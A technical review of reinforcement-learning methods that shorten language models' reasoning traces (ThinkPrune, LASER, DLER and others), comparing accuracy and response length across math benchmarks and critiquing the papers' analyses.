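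A one-shot variant starts at a limit of 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000 tokens and selects its checkpoint by the same rule. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) writes plain truncation and ThinkPrune as the same reward, except that ThinkPrune has a target length that the trainer lowers by hand. It gives the three limits as 4,096, 3,072 and 2,048 tokens, a small discrepancy that anyone repeating the experiment would need to resolve.

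### Results for three models

Hou and colleagues applied the method to three models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ("Distill-1.5B" below) learned to reason by imitation alone. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview is the same model after further reinforcement learning, and QwQ-32B was also trained with reinforcement learning. They tested the models on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME, the 2023 AMC and OlympiadBench, sampling 16 or 64 responses to each problem with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. The table gives the average accuracy and response length over the four tests.

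| Limit in training (tokens) | Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.8%, 10,355 | 65.7%, 5,914 | 85.6%, 8,763 |
| 4,000 | 58.2%, 5,232 | 64.0%, 4,037 | 83.5%, 5,300 |
| 3,000 | 57.1%, 4,940 | 62.6%, 3,626 | 83.3%, 5,001 |
| 2,000 | 56.9%, 4,650 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 82.7%, 4,824 |
| 4,000, then 3,000 | 57.1%, 4,062 | 64.2%, 3,741 | 82.9%, 4,936 |
| 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 | 57.4%, 3,574 | 63.2%, 3,370 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

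After all three rounds, responses are 65% shorter for Distill-1.5B, 43% for DeepScaleR and 49% for QwQ, with a small change in average accuracy. According to the paper's introduction, DeepScaleR and QwQ lose 2% in average accuracy, but in the table they lose 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points. The introduction also gives Distill-1.5B's average response length on MATH-500 as more than 15,000 tokens, which is close to its average on the AIME, so the two tests were probably mixed up.

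Accuracy fell more on AIME, the hardest test, than it did on average. It went from 29.4% to 27.1% for Distill-1.5B, from 40.3% to 36.5% for DeepScaleR and from 78.8% to 72.5% for QwQ. The test has only 30 problems, so the smallest drop is less than one problem, but accuracy fell for all three models. Relative to the original accuracy, the drops are 8%, 9% and 8%, just under the 10% that the selection rule allows on earlier AIME problems. This is roughly what the rule should produce, since it looks for the checkpoint with the shortest responses whose accuracy is still above the floor. A stricter floor would probably give longer responses and a smaller drop in accuracy.

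Distill-1.5B's slight gain in average accuracy comes from the AMC, where it rose from 70.3% to 73.2%. Without the AMC, its average fell from 52.3% to 52.2%. Overlap with the training data is a concern for the AMC, because the training set consists of past AMC and AIME problems, and Hou and colleagues don't report checking it for test problems. They also don't report checking it for the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems used for validation. If the model had trained on some of those, its validation accuracy could stay steady while its reasoning got worse, and the floor would be too lenient.

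The Distill-1.5B result is also hard to interpret because almost any reinforcement learning on mathematics might have raised this model's accuracy. Hou and colleagues call the model "unsaturated" for this reason. DeepScaleR began as the same model, and further training that did not aim at brevity took it to 65.7%, with responses 43% shorter than Distill-1.5B's. The pruned model's stable accuracy could therefore combine a gain from the extra training with a loss from the limit. Training Distill-1.5B on the same 2,470 problems with a generous limit would separate the two, but the paper has no such run. DeepScaleR and QwQ had less room to improve, so their losses are a better guide to how much the limit reduces accuracy.

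### Whether the rounds help

For the two smaller models, lowering the limit in three rounds worked better than setting it to 2,000 tokens from the start. Distill-1.5B's responses were 23% shorter, and its accuracy was half a point higher. DeepScaleR's responses were about the same length, but its accuracy was 1.5 points higher. QwQ's responses were 7% shorter and its accuracy was 0.3 points lower, so the rounds didn't improve its tradeoff between length and accuracy.

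The gains may come from keeping more responses within the limit during training. Distill-1.5B averaged 10,030 tokens on the AMC before training, so a limit of 2,000 would cut off most of its responses to similar problems. Many groups would then contain no successful response and produce no update. A limit of 4,000 lets more responses finish, and the model already writes less by the time the limit drops to 3,000.

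But a model trained in three rounds may also get more training than one trained in a single round. Hou and colleagues don't report the number of steps in any run, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the schedule from that of extra training. For Distill-1.5B, setting the one-shot limit at 2,000 tokens instead of 4,000 shortened responses by only 11%, while two more rounds after the 4,000-token one shortened them by 32%. Longer training could explain this difference just as well as gradual lowering. A longer run also offers more checkpoints to choose from, and the rule always takes the shortest that passes. The missing comparison is a single run at 2,000 tokens with as many steps as the three rounds together.

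Hou and colleagues suggest that the limit became too tight for QwQ. They plotted the best AIME accuracy the model reached at each average response length during training. Its responses could shrink from about 14,000 tokens to 8,000 while accuracy stayed close to the original, but accuracy fell steeply below a certain length. The model from the third round averages 7,631 tokens on the AIME.

In the steep part of their plot, the run with the 4,000-token limit did worse than the run with the 3,000-token limit. If tightness alone caused the drop, the looser limit should have done less harm. Unsuitable training settings or chance differences between runs may have contributed. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that better settings and data might help, but they left this to future work because training a 32-billion-parameter model is expensive. The threshold is based on two runs of one model, so it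 may not mark a minimum length that QwQ's reasoning needs.

### Similar cuts on easy and hard problems

Hou and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at different points and concluded that ThinkPrune adapts to difficulty, because it removed more thinking tokens on MATH-500 than on the AIME. Without interruptions, the models shortened their responses by similar proportions on all four benchmarks. The table below compares each original model with the same model after three rounds, including a 7-billion-parameter Distill model that they added in the December version of the paper.

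| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-1.5B | 65% | 70% | 68% | 64% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 39% | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| QwQ-32B | 50% | 54% | 50% | 45% |
| Distill-7B | 39% | 44% | 42% | 39% |

DeepScaleR's responses shrank by a larger percentage on the AIME than on MATH-500, and every model's responses lost far more tokens on the AIME. For Distill-1.5B, the average response lost 9,853 tokens on the AIME and 3,622 on MATH-500.

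The cuts were nearly uniform across MATH-500 and the AIME, which suggests that the models learned to write more tersely on all problems. If they had learned which problems need long reasoning, they should have cut much more on MATH-500 than on the AIME. A general shift to terser writing would also fit the tendency of easier problems to dominate the updates under a low limit.

The model also gave shorter responses in other subjects. After three rounds of training on mathematics alone, Distill-1.5B's responses were 54% shorter on GPQA, 56% shorter on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 53% shorter on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. Its accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the shortening generalizes. It is weaker evidence that the shortening does no harm, because the model started at only 32.7% on GPQA, where random guessing scores 25%, and so had little accuracy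 to lose there.

### Running past the training limit

The final Distill-1.5B model was trained under a 2,000-token limit, yet its AIME responses average 5,631 tokens. QwQ's average 7,631. Even on MATH-500, where Distill-1.5B averages 1,938 tokens, many responses must run past 2,000. Hou and colleagues take the long AIME responses as a sign that pruning leaves the model's deep thinking unharmed. But pruning shortened AIME and MATH-500 responses by the same proportion, so the AIME responses may remain long because they started out nearly three times as long. The loss of AIME accuracy also suggests some harm.

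Two features of the training make overruns likely at test time. First, the software stops every training response at the limit, which is 2,000 tokens in the last round, so no update directly affects what the model does past that point. If a trace gets that far at test time, the model continues with whatever habits it still has. Second, when all 16 responses to a hard problem hit the limit, there is no update, so the model doesn't learn from that problem to finish sooner.

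The prompt may contribute too. If a test prompt leaves out the instruction about length, the model gets no explicit mention of a limit.

The average length can also mislead. If 12% of AIME responses got stuck and ran to the 32,768-token test limit while the rest averaged 2,000 tokens, the overall average would be about 5,700, close to the reported figure. A model that thinks at length about every hard problem could have the same average. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), a study of models with some parameters removed, distinguishes looping text from text that makes progress. Applying that distinction to ThinkPrune's long responses, or reporting the median length and cut-off rate, would help show whether those responses contain useful reasoning.

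### What disappears from the traces

To find out what the shorter traces leave out, Hou and colleagues counted certain phrases in Distill-1.5B's MATH-500 responses before and after pruning. Hesitation phrases, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", became much less common per 1,000 tokens. Self-checking phrases, such as "Double-check", became slightly less common, while phrases that accompany calculation, such as "Let me compute" and "Therefore", became slightly more common.

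The counts per 1,000 tokens understate how much checking disappeared, because the final model's MATH-500 responses are 65% shorter. A phrase that stayed at one use per 1,000 tokens would fall from about 5.6 uses per response to 1.9. A slight fall in the rate of self-checking phrases therefore means each response contains about a third as many, or fewer.

Hou and colleagues also had GPT-4o divide the responses into phases of problem solving and counted the steps in each phase. The last column below is an estimate that assumes the total number of steps fell by 65%, as the number of tokens did.

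| Kind of step | Share before | Share after | Estimated change in steps per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing or simplifying | 22.2% | 31.6% | −50% |
| Reassessing and verifying | 15.2% | 8.7% | −80% |
| Exploring alternative approaches | 10.9% | 3.7% | −88% |
| Finalizing and presenting the answer | 23.9% | 13.3% | −81% |

Calculation makes up a larger share of the shorter trace, but the total amount of calculation probably falls too. Some of the lost calculation would have been part of the abandoned checks, since rechecking a total involves computing it again.

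In one of two published examples, the model solves *x* = √(11 − 2*x*) + 4. The original model uses 455 tokens for its attempt and another 1,216 for four rounds of checking. The pruned model uses 418 tokens for its attempt and 132 for a single check. The attempt hardly changed, and dropping three checks probably did no harm on an equation this simple.

The other example asks for the fewest miles a woman can walk in February if she walks four miles every third day. Both models first get 40, by having her start on the first of the month. The original model spends 453 tokens understanding the problem and 991 verifying its wrong answer. It is partway into a second attempt when the software stops it at 2,000 tokens and makes it answer, and it gives 40. The pruned model spends 166 tokens on understanding and 324 on a check, then tries a later starting day and reaches 36, which is correct. Less repetition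 left it room to try the later day. Hou and colleagues chose both examples, though, and the examples don't show how often a dropped check would have caught an error. The fall in AIME accuracy suggests that it sometimes would have.

Heavy reinforcement learning can also make reasoning hard to read, with mixed languages or garbled text. Hou and colleagues tested for this with perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another model to predict. A perplexity of 2 means that the other model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Measured with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the perplexity of MATH-500 traces went from 1.91 to 1.90 for Distill-1.5B, from 1.95 to 2.02 for DeepScaleR and from 2.37 to 2.24 for QwQ. These small changes make it unlikely that the models compressed their reasoning into a private shorthand. However, a fluent trace can have low perplexity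 without supporting its answer, so this check doesn't show whether the models guessed.

### Interrupting the original model instead

Budget forcing shortens reasoning at test time and takes less compute than training the model to reason more briefly. The software ends the trace after a set number of tokens and has the model answer immediately. It can also lengthen a trace by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop. Hou and colleagues' version closes the trace and adds the words "Final Answer".

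ThinkPrune applied budget forcing to the models before and after pruning and compared their accuracy at equal numbers of thinking tokens. The Distill-1.5B model from the third round consistently beat the original, and on MATH-500 it reached similar accuracy with about half the thinking tokens. A model that wasn't trained under a limit doesn't organize its reasoning to fit one, so a cut at 2,000 tokens may land in the middle of a second attempt, as in the February problem. Training under the limit rewards the model for putting the useful steps first.

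Stopping at a fixed count is crude because it ignores whether the trace has already reached an answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports results for Distill-7B with a classifier that determines when to stop the trace and force an answer. Its most aggressive setting can be compared with ThinkPrune's three rounds on the same model.

| Method | MATH-500 length | MATH-500 accuracy (points) | AIME length | AIME accuracy (points) |
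|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stops the trace | −34% | −0.5 | −15% | −7.2 |
| ThinkPrune | −39% | −0.3 | −39% | −3.2 |

On MATH-500, the two methods shorten traces by similar amounts and lose little accuracy. On the AIME, ThinkPrune shortens traces more than twice as much and loses less than half as much accuracy. Interrupting a trace can remove only the part after the model is able to answer, which may be very little on a hard problem. A trained model can also leave out false starts and restatements earlier in the trace. The comparison is rough because the two papers test differently. The original model scores 77.4% on MATH-500 in *OS-Pruner* and 93.6% in Hou and colleagues' evaluation.

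Hou and colleagues also compared ThinkPrune with rewards that penalize length. On Distill-1.5B, with the same training data and settings, ThinkPrune averaged 57.4% accuracy and 3,574 tokens, while a penalty from the Kimi k1.5 model averaged 56.7% and 4,150 tokens. On Distill-7B, both methods averaged 75.1%, but ThinkPrune's three rounds brought the average length to 4,832 tokens, compared with 5,650 for the Kimi penalty. ThinkPrune's 4,000-token version and a different penalty, which compares each response's length with the rest of its group, both averaged 75.8% and about 5,850 tokens on the 7B model. A hard limit can therefore match more elaborate rewards, though these results don't show that it is generally better.

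The paper's comparison of the two on Distill-1.5B is not usable because the table probably mixes two scoring methods, which would put ThinkPrune at a disadvantage. Hou and colleagues say they rescored these results with a more reliable answer checker, which raised the original model's OlympiadBench accuracy from 44.7% to 52.1%, but ThinkPrune's accuracies are identical to those from the earlier checker.

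### Tests of the released models

Hou and colleagues have released trained checkpoints, including Shiyu-Lab's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview-thinkprune-iter2k*. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) tested the third-round Distill-1.5B checkpoint on MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the AIME of 2024 and 2025. They capped responses at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, far below the 32,768 in Hou and colleagues' tests.

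The pruned model did reasonably well at 4,096 tokens but struggled at 2,048 and below. Although its last training round had a limit of 2,000, its responses often overran that limit. They average 1,938 tokens on MATH-500 and far more on the other tests, so a cap of 2,048 stops many before they answer. The ThinkPrune prompt that Xiang and colleagues print contains no instruction about length, so the model may also have lacked a cue that it had learned to rely on.

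Xiang and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that ThinkPrune shortens responses "through truncation rather than learned adaptation". Every model in the test faced the same caps, and the pruned model's responses are much shorter than the original's even without truncation. A fairer conclusion is that a user who needs answers within 2,000 tokens can't rely on training with that limit to provide them.

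They also measured how much longer each model's responses were on hard problems than on easy ones, dividing the average length on the 30% of problems the model solved least often by the average on the 30% it solved most often. The ratio was 2.81 for ThinkPrune, 2.41 for the original DeepScaleR and 5.35 for their own method, which penalizes each token more heavily on problems that the model usually solves.

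ThinkPrune's higher ratio is only weak evidence that it adapts to difficulty rather than cutting uniformly. DeepScaleR isn't the model that this checkpoint started from, and the 4,096-token cap distorts the ratio. Suppose a model uses 3,000 tokens on an easy problem and would use 9,000 on a hard one. Under the cap, the ratio is 4,096/3,000, or about 1.4. If pruning halves both lengths, the hard response would take 4,500 tokens and still hit the cap. The ratio then doubles to 4,096/1,500, or about 2.7, even though pruning cut both responses by the same proportion. The original Distill-1.5B averaged 4,007 tokens on the AIME under this cap, so the cap was cutting off its responses to hard problems in the same way.

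Xiang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. They trained their main model from DeepScaleR, which starts out more accurate than Distill-1.5B, but they also trained a version from Distill-1.5B. Under the 4,096-token cap, that version scored 81% on MATH-500 with an average of 862 tokens, while the original model scored 72% with 2,804. ThinkPrune scored 83.2% with 1,938 tokens, but with a much higher cap and different sampling settings. The gap in length is wide enough to suggest that ThinkPrune leaves much unnecessary text on easy problems, where many responses already finish below the limit.

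## Later methods that train against a hard limit

ThinkPrune's models lost the most accuracy on the AIME, and later researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the reward doesn't distinguish a long correct solution from a wrong one. Another is that the reward is adequate but the training algorithm handles it badly.

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* measured the loss under a single fixed limit, without ThinkPrune's rounds. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 competition problems and tested it on MATH-500, the AIME, the AMC and OlympiadBench. The last two rows of the table show LASER, the paper's own method.

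| Training | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.9% | 28.9% | 10,177 |
| Limit of 8,192 tokens | 55.3% | 24.8% | 2,915 |
| Limit of 6,144 tokens | 52.3% | 20.2% | 2,009 |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 49.4% | 19.2% | 1,646 |
| LASER, target of 2,048 | 57.1% | 29.2% | 2,895 |
| LASER, target of 8,192 | 60.2% | 31.5% | 4,509 |

A limit of 8,192 tokens cut the average length by 71% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, but by 4.1 points on the AIME. More than 75% of responses to AIME problems exceeded that limit, compared with 15% on MATH-500. In training, the share of responses cut off started above 45% and was still above 10% after 200 steps.

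### A bonus instead of a cut

LASER came out of an attempt to write many length-control methods as one formula:

$$\hat{R} = C + \lambda S$$

Here *C* scores correctness, *S* scores length, and λ determines which responses the length score applies to. Truncation is the special case in which *C* is 0, λ is 1, and *S* is the ordinary correctness reward for a response within the limit. A response that exceeds the limit gets the score of a wrong answer, which is −0.5 in these experiments. LASER keeps the correctness reward as *C* and adds 0.5 if a correct response stays within a target length. Generation can run to 16,384 tokens, so few responses get cut off.

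Suppose a group has 4 correct responses within the target, 4 correct responses beyond it and 8 wrong answers.

| Response | Advantage under truncation | Advantage under LASER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and within the target | +1.73 | +1.26 |
| Correct but longer | −0.58 | +0.70 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.98 |

The update makes the long correct solutions less likely under truncation but more likely under LASER, though by less than the short ones. LASER applies its full pressure for brevity only when the model has mastered a problem. If all 16 responses are correct and half exceed the target length, each of the longer responses has an advantage of −1.

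LASER with a target of 2,048 tokens produced responses of almost the same average length as truncation at 8,192, and its accuracy was 1.8 points higher. This supports the idea that truncation wastes good solutions. But LASER also allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens during training, so part of its gain may come from the higher limit rather than the shape of the reward. The higher limit also makes each training step use more compute.

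### Three repairs to the training algorithm

Liu and colleagues kept the zero reward for any response over 4,000 tokens and changed the algorithm instead. Their method, DLER ("Doing Length Penalty Right"), fixes three faults that they blame for the lost accuracy.

The first is noise in the advantages. They sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems from the 7-billion-parameter Distill model and averaged the variance of the advantages within each group. It was 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. They take this as a sign that a tight limit makes training less stable.

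These figures may be the variance of the advantages rather than of the rewards. Rewards of 0 and 1 can't have a variance much above 0.25, so 0.40 is too high. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages have a variance of 1 in any group with both outcomes and 0 in any group with only one. An average of 0.40 would then mean that 40% of the groups had mixed outcomes, which fits the team's separate finding that nearly half the groups scored all zeros at this limit. If so, the tight limit gave more groups a usable signal, although much of that signal was about finishing in time.

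Their mathematical argument also has a gap. It models rewards as a true value plus normally distributed noise and concludes that more noise makes the advantages more biased. The last step assumes that the average of the reciprocal of the standard deviation rises with the noise, but it falls.

The fix in DLER is easier to defend than the explanation of the problem. DLER still subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, but it divides the differences by their standard deviation across the whole batch. The table shows the effect in a hypothetical batch of four groups, with 0, 1, 8 and 14 successes out of 16.

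| Successes in the group | Success and failure, divided by the group's spread | Success and failure, divided by the batch's spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87, −0.26 | +2.90, −0.19 |
| 8 | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.55, −1.55 |
| 14 | +0.38, −2.65 | +0.39, −2.71 |

Since every group now has the same divisor, the relative weights are the same as in GRPO without any division. Lone successes therefore have less influence, which seems sensible because under a tight limit they may well be lucky guesses.

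The accuracy of ordinary GRPO on the 2024 AIME kept falling as responses became shorter. With batch normalization, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 points higher at about the same length. Three points is roughly one AIME problem, but the different trends of the two runs over many checkpoints are more convincing than a single score.

The second fault is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When it collapses, the model writes nearly the same response every time, so a group of responses no longer contains alternatives to compare.

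Liu and colleagues trace the collapse to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops rewarding a token once its probability has moved too far in one step. The rule affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which often begin a new line of reasoning. These words tend to have low probabilities, so a cap of 20% on the relative increase leaves them little room to grow. DLER raises the cap on increases to 28% and leaves the cap on decreases at 20%. A token that reached the cap ten steps in a row would become about 6 times as likely under the old cap and about 12 times as likely under the new one.

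Raising the upper cap protects words that lengthen responses, even though the method is meant to shorten them. The cap matters only for tokens with a positive advantage, which here means tokens in correct responses that finished in time, so raising it helps the model keep the changes of direction that led to correct answers within the limit. With the higher cap, entropy fell at first and then rose.

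The third fault is the large share of groups in which every response scores the same. Like DAPO, DLER replaces these groups with new ones, which requires extra sampling. If 40% of groups have differing scores, the system has to sample about two and a half times as many groups as the batch holds.

Discarding these groups also helps explain why responses first shrink and then grow toward the limit. Early updates mostly reward finishing in time. As responses get shorter, the model answers the easiest problems correctly on every attempt, so those groups are discarded. Harder problems enter the batch once the model occasionally solves them, and on these a 3,500-token response may earn a reward that a 2,000-token response would miss. Some of the growth probably reflects only this change in the mix of problems, because Liu and colleagues plotted the average response length in the training batch,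 not on a fixed set of problems.

They added the repairs one at a time, so each comparison shows what a repair adds to the earlier ones. No run used the higher cap or the resampling alone.

### Accuracy and length after DLER

The table shows average results on five mathematics tests, with 16 responses per problem and a test-time limit of about 32,000 tokens. Other teams trained the rival models from the same starting points and released them.

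| Model | 1.5B: accuracy, tokens | 7B: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.7%, 10,499 | 68.0%, 7,747 |
| LC-R1 | 48.9%, 5,180 | 65.3%, 3,671 |
| AdaptThink | 51.6%, 3,769 | 66.7%, 5,334 |
| LASER-DE | 54.6%, 4,882 | 67.9%, 3,209 |
| DLER | 56.7%, 2,466 | 69.7%, 2,405 |

DLER has the highest accuracy and the shortest responses in both columns. Its models also mostly stay within their training limit even when allowed far more tokens. The 1.5B model averages 3,551 tokens on the AIME, while ThinkPrune's 1.5B models far exceeded their limits.

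The best evidence that the algorithm matters is the comparison between DLER and the plain truncation runs. Both started from the same 1.5B model, used the same training problems and had a limit of about 4,000 tokens. AIME accuracy fell from 28.9% to 19.2% with plain truncation but rose from 29.8% to 34.4% with DLER. The two teams also differed in other settings, and DLER's responses are longer, but the 15-point gap in final accuracy is too large to attribute to chance.

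Liu and colleagues also ran DLER with other length penalties, including LASER's. All of these beat the versions trained without DLER. None was clearly better than truncation, and switching penalties mainly changed the balance between accuracy and length. Training with truncation took the least compute because generation stops at the limit.

The DLER paper concludes that its method "fully recovers" the lost accuracy, but it compares the result with the model before any of this training. As with ThinkPrune, the extra training could have raised accuracy and hidden a loss caused by the limit. The paper has no run with a generous limit to separate the two effects.

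Results from repeated sampling suggest that the limit has a downside. Liu and colleagues counted an AIME problem as solved if any of several parallel responses was correct, and recorded the average time per problem on one processor.

| Responses per problem | Original 7B: solved, seconds | DLER 7B: solved, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4%, 93 | 55.6%, 24 |
| 4 | 77.8%, 144 | 66.7%, 27 |
| 16 | 83.3%, 221 | 75.2%, 34 |
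| 256 | not reported | 83.3%, 85 |

The DLER paper emphasizes speed. In less time than the original model needs for one response, the DLER model can write 256 and solve 28 percentage points more of the problems. But the original solves more problems when both models get the same number of repeated attempts. Since the two are equally accurate on a single attempt, the DLER model must be more consistent on some problems and have lost others almost entirely. Luck also starts to help with 256 attempts, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 uniform random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A user who doesn't know the answer also needs a way to pick the right response from the 256.

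DLER shortened wrong responses more than correct ones. On the AIME, the 7B model's wrong responses fell from an average of 736 steps to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108. The model now stops at about the same point whether or not it has succeeded. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in overthinking. The model could equally be committing early to answers on problems it used to solve occasionally, which would fit its lower score over many attempts.

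### Merging the trained model with the original

DLER did less well on a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, which had already been trained extensively on data that outsiders may not have. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, DLER cut the model's average response length from 5,996 tokens to 2,735, but AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to public training problems that are too easy for such a model.

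Their remedy needs no further training. They subtract the original model's parameters from the trained model's, keep the largest quarter of the changes, multiply them by 0.7 and add them back to the original. The merged model scored 66.7% on the AIME and averaged 3,237 tokens over all the tests. Simply averaging the two models either recovered little accuracy or made responses much longer.

Merging seems to select a point between the two models rather than avoid the trade-off between accuracy and length. It lengthened AIME responses from 3,867 tokens to 5,013, which may explain part of the recovered accuracy. The loss and the recovery also each amount to about one problem.

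### Tighter limits for easier problems

The difficulty-aware version of DLER gives easier problems a lower limit, since they may need less text. If more than half of the group's responses to a problem are correct, the limit is 2,000 tokens, and otherwise it stays at 4,000. The lower limit can produce updates from groups that would otherwise produce none. If all 16 responses to a problem are correct but 6 of them run past 2,000 tokens, those 6 get a reward of zero, so the rewards differ and the group produces an update.

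Another 150 steps of this training shortened the 1.5B model's responses by 15%. For the 7B model, Liu and colleagues report 11% in one place and 12% in another, but the figures in their table give 10%. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 points for the 1.5B model and fell by 0.2 points for the 7B model. There was no comparison run that continued for 150 steps at the old limit, so it isn't clear how much the second limit contributed to these changes.

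Responses shrank by a larger percentage on the harder problems, although the tighter limit was meant for problems more like those in MATH. The 1.5B model's responses shrank by 10% on MATH and 19% on the AIME, and the 7B model's shrank by 9% on MATH and 11% on the AIME.

LASER-D, the difficulty-aware version of LASER, sets its targets automatically. It sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by the share of correct responses in the group. Every 20 steps or so, it samples responses to about 500 training problems and finds the shortest target for each level that satisfies

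$$P \times |C| \ge 1$$

where *P* is the share of responses that fit within the target and |*C*| is the smallest number of correct responses a group at that level can have. With eight responses per problem, |*C*| is 6, 3 and 1. The target for easy problems therefore only has to fit a sixth of the responses, and the target for medium ones a third. For hard problems it has to fit all of them, so the model is under almost no pressure there. The extra sampling adds 3.5% to the computation.

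The 1.5B model trained this way reached 60.3% average accuracy with 3,520 tokens, about the same accuracy as the best plain LASER run with 22% fewer tokens. A 7B version scored 75.4% with 3,315 tokens, compared with 72.2% and 3,598 tokens for truncation at 8,192 tokens. A variant called LASER-DE also softens the penalty on long wrong answers to encourage exploration. It is the only variant the paper tried on a 32B model, where responses became 38% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

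Even LASER-D, which adjusts its length targets for difficulty, cut the 1.5B model's responses by nearly the same proportion on MATH-500 (63%) and the AIME (64%). ThinkPrune's cuts were just as uniform, although it doesn't adjust for difficulty. Targets that depend on difficulty seem to improve accuracy for a given length, perhaps by preventing bad updates on hard problems, but there is little evidence that they teach a model to tell easy problems from hard ones.

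### Several problems under one limit

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts three problems in one prompt and limits the whole response to 5,120 tokens, about 1,700 per problem. The model can divide these tokens unevenly. Solutions of 1,000, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens fit within the shared limit, whereas a separate limit of 1,700 for each problem would cut off the third. Tokens that the model wastes on the first problem leave fewer for the last.

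A response that hits this limit can still score above zero, because answers it has already given count. The reward is 2 times the share of correct answers, plus 1 if all three answers appear in the required format. If the model has correctly answered the first two problems before reaching the limit, it still gets credit for them.

| Third problem | Accuracy part | Format part | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
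| The limit stops the trace before an answer | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Wrong answer | 1.33 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Giving any third answer earns 1 point, and getting it right adds only 0.67. The format part of the reward strongly encourages the model to guess when space runs short, although Yang and colleagues describe the reward as based purely on accuracy.

Both trained models used fewer tokens when tested on single problems. JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B used 40 to 63% fewer. Its accuracy rose on three tests and fell on two, from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500 and from 40.0% to 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a shared limit of 8,000 tokens, used 16 to 32% fewer and improved on all five tests. Its AIME score rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, a difference of four problems out of 30. Every AIME and AMC score in the comparison corresponds to a whole number of problems, which suggests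 that the scores come from one response per problem and are therefore very noisy.

The choice of limit also affected accuracy. The 1.5B model did worse on all five tests with a limit of 4,096 tokens than with 5,120. With 6,144, it did worse than with 5,120 on the AIME, the AMC and Minerva, but better on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The loss on the AIME amounts to one problem, and the loss on the AMC to three. Yang and colleagues chose 5,120 as the best compromise, though the evidence that 6,144 harms accuracy is weak.

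The paper also does not include a run with one problem per response and a limit of about 1,700 tokens. Such a run would show whether sharing the limit helps or whether any equally tight limit would have the same effect.

### Whether length penalties make training collapse

Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim, concluding that hard constraints "fundamentally outperform soft penalties". They tested a reward that weighted accuracy at either 2 or 5 and subtracted the response's length divided by the maximum length, so that every token lowered it. In both runs the model learned to write almost nothing and its accuracy fell to zero, while training with the shared limit stayed stable.

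The penalty was harsh. If these runs kept the format reward, three instant wrong guesses would score about 1. A response that used the full 5,120 tokens and got a share *a* of the problems right would score 2*a* + 1 − 1, or 2*a*. Working through the problems would therefore score higher than guessing only if the model solved more than half of them within the limit. With the accuracy weight at 5, that threshold falls to a fifth, so the arithmetic explains the first collapse better than the second.

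The penalty also applied to wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by length, so the update favors the shortest response. LASER avoids this by giving its bonus only to correct responses. Yang and colleagues kept the penalty's weight at 1, so they didn't test this design with a weaker penalty.

Other teams have used soft penalties without such a collapse. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* trained a 1.5B model with three kinds of penalty at a range of strengths. One run failed because of a numerical problem but succeeded when the researchers repeated it. Hou and colleagues found that ThinkPrune and two length penalties gave similar results on a 7B model. The collapse shows that a badly balanced penalty can ruin training. A hard limit avoids this risk because it has no penalty weight to set, although a limit that is far too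 low also does damage.

### A target that shrinks during training

*Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) also lowers its length target in stages, from 256 tokens to 87, but uses a soft reward. The length reward rises steadily until the response reaches the target, then declines to zero at twice the target. Correctness and format earn separate rewards, so a correct answer that runs too long still scores well. This avoids the main danger of lowering a hard limit, that all the responses to a problem suddenly score zero.

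They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with either a shrinking token target or a fixed target of 87. Both models ended up at just under 90 tokens per response, but accuracy was 86.2% with the shrinking target and 82.7% with the fixed one. When they trained on MATH500 instead, accuracy was 43.4% with the shrinking target and 38.8% with the fixed one, and the shrinking target also gave shorter responses. These runs support starting with a larger target more directly than ThinkPrune's do, because the comparison doesn't add extra rounds of training.

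The schedule for lowering the target also affected accuracy. By default, the target falls by 30% at each stage, so the largest cut comes first. Lowering it in equal steps instead raised average accuracy over five tests from 57.9% to 60.0%, with responses only 5 tokens longer. A single large cut halfway through training did worst, at 52.4%, mostly because accuracy on MATH500 dropped to 9.8%.

The shape of the length reward had a similar effect. When any response up to the target length earned the full length reward, responses shrank from 135 tokens to 94 and accuracy fell from 57.9% to 55.0%. A hard limit also treats all lengths below it alike, but a hard limit with an outcome reward would not reward wrong answers. Here, even a wrong answer of ten tokens earned the full length reward.

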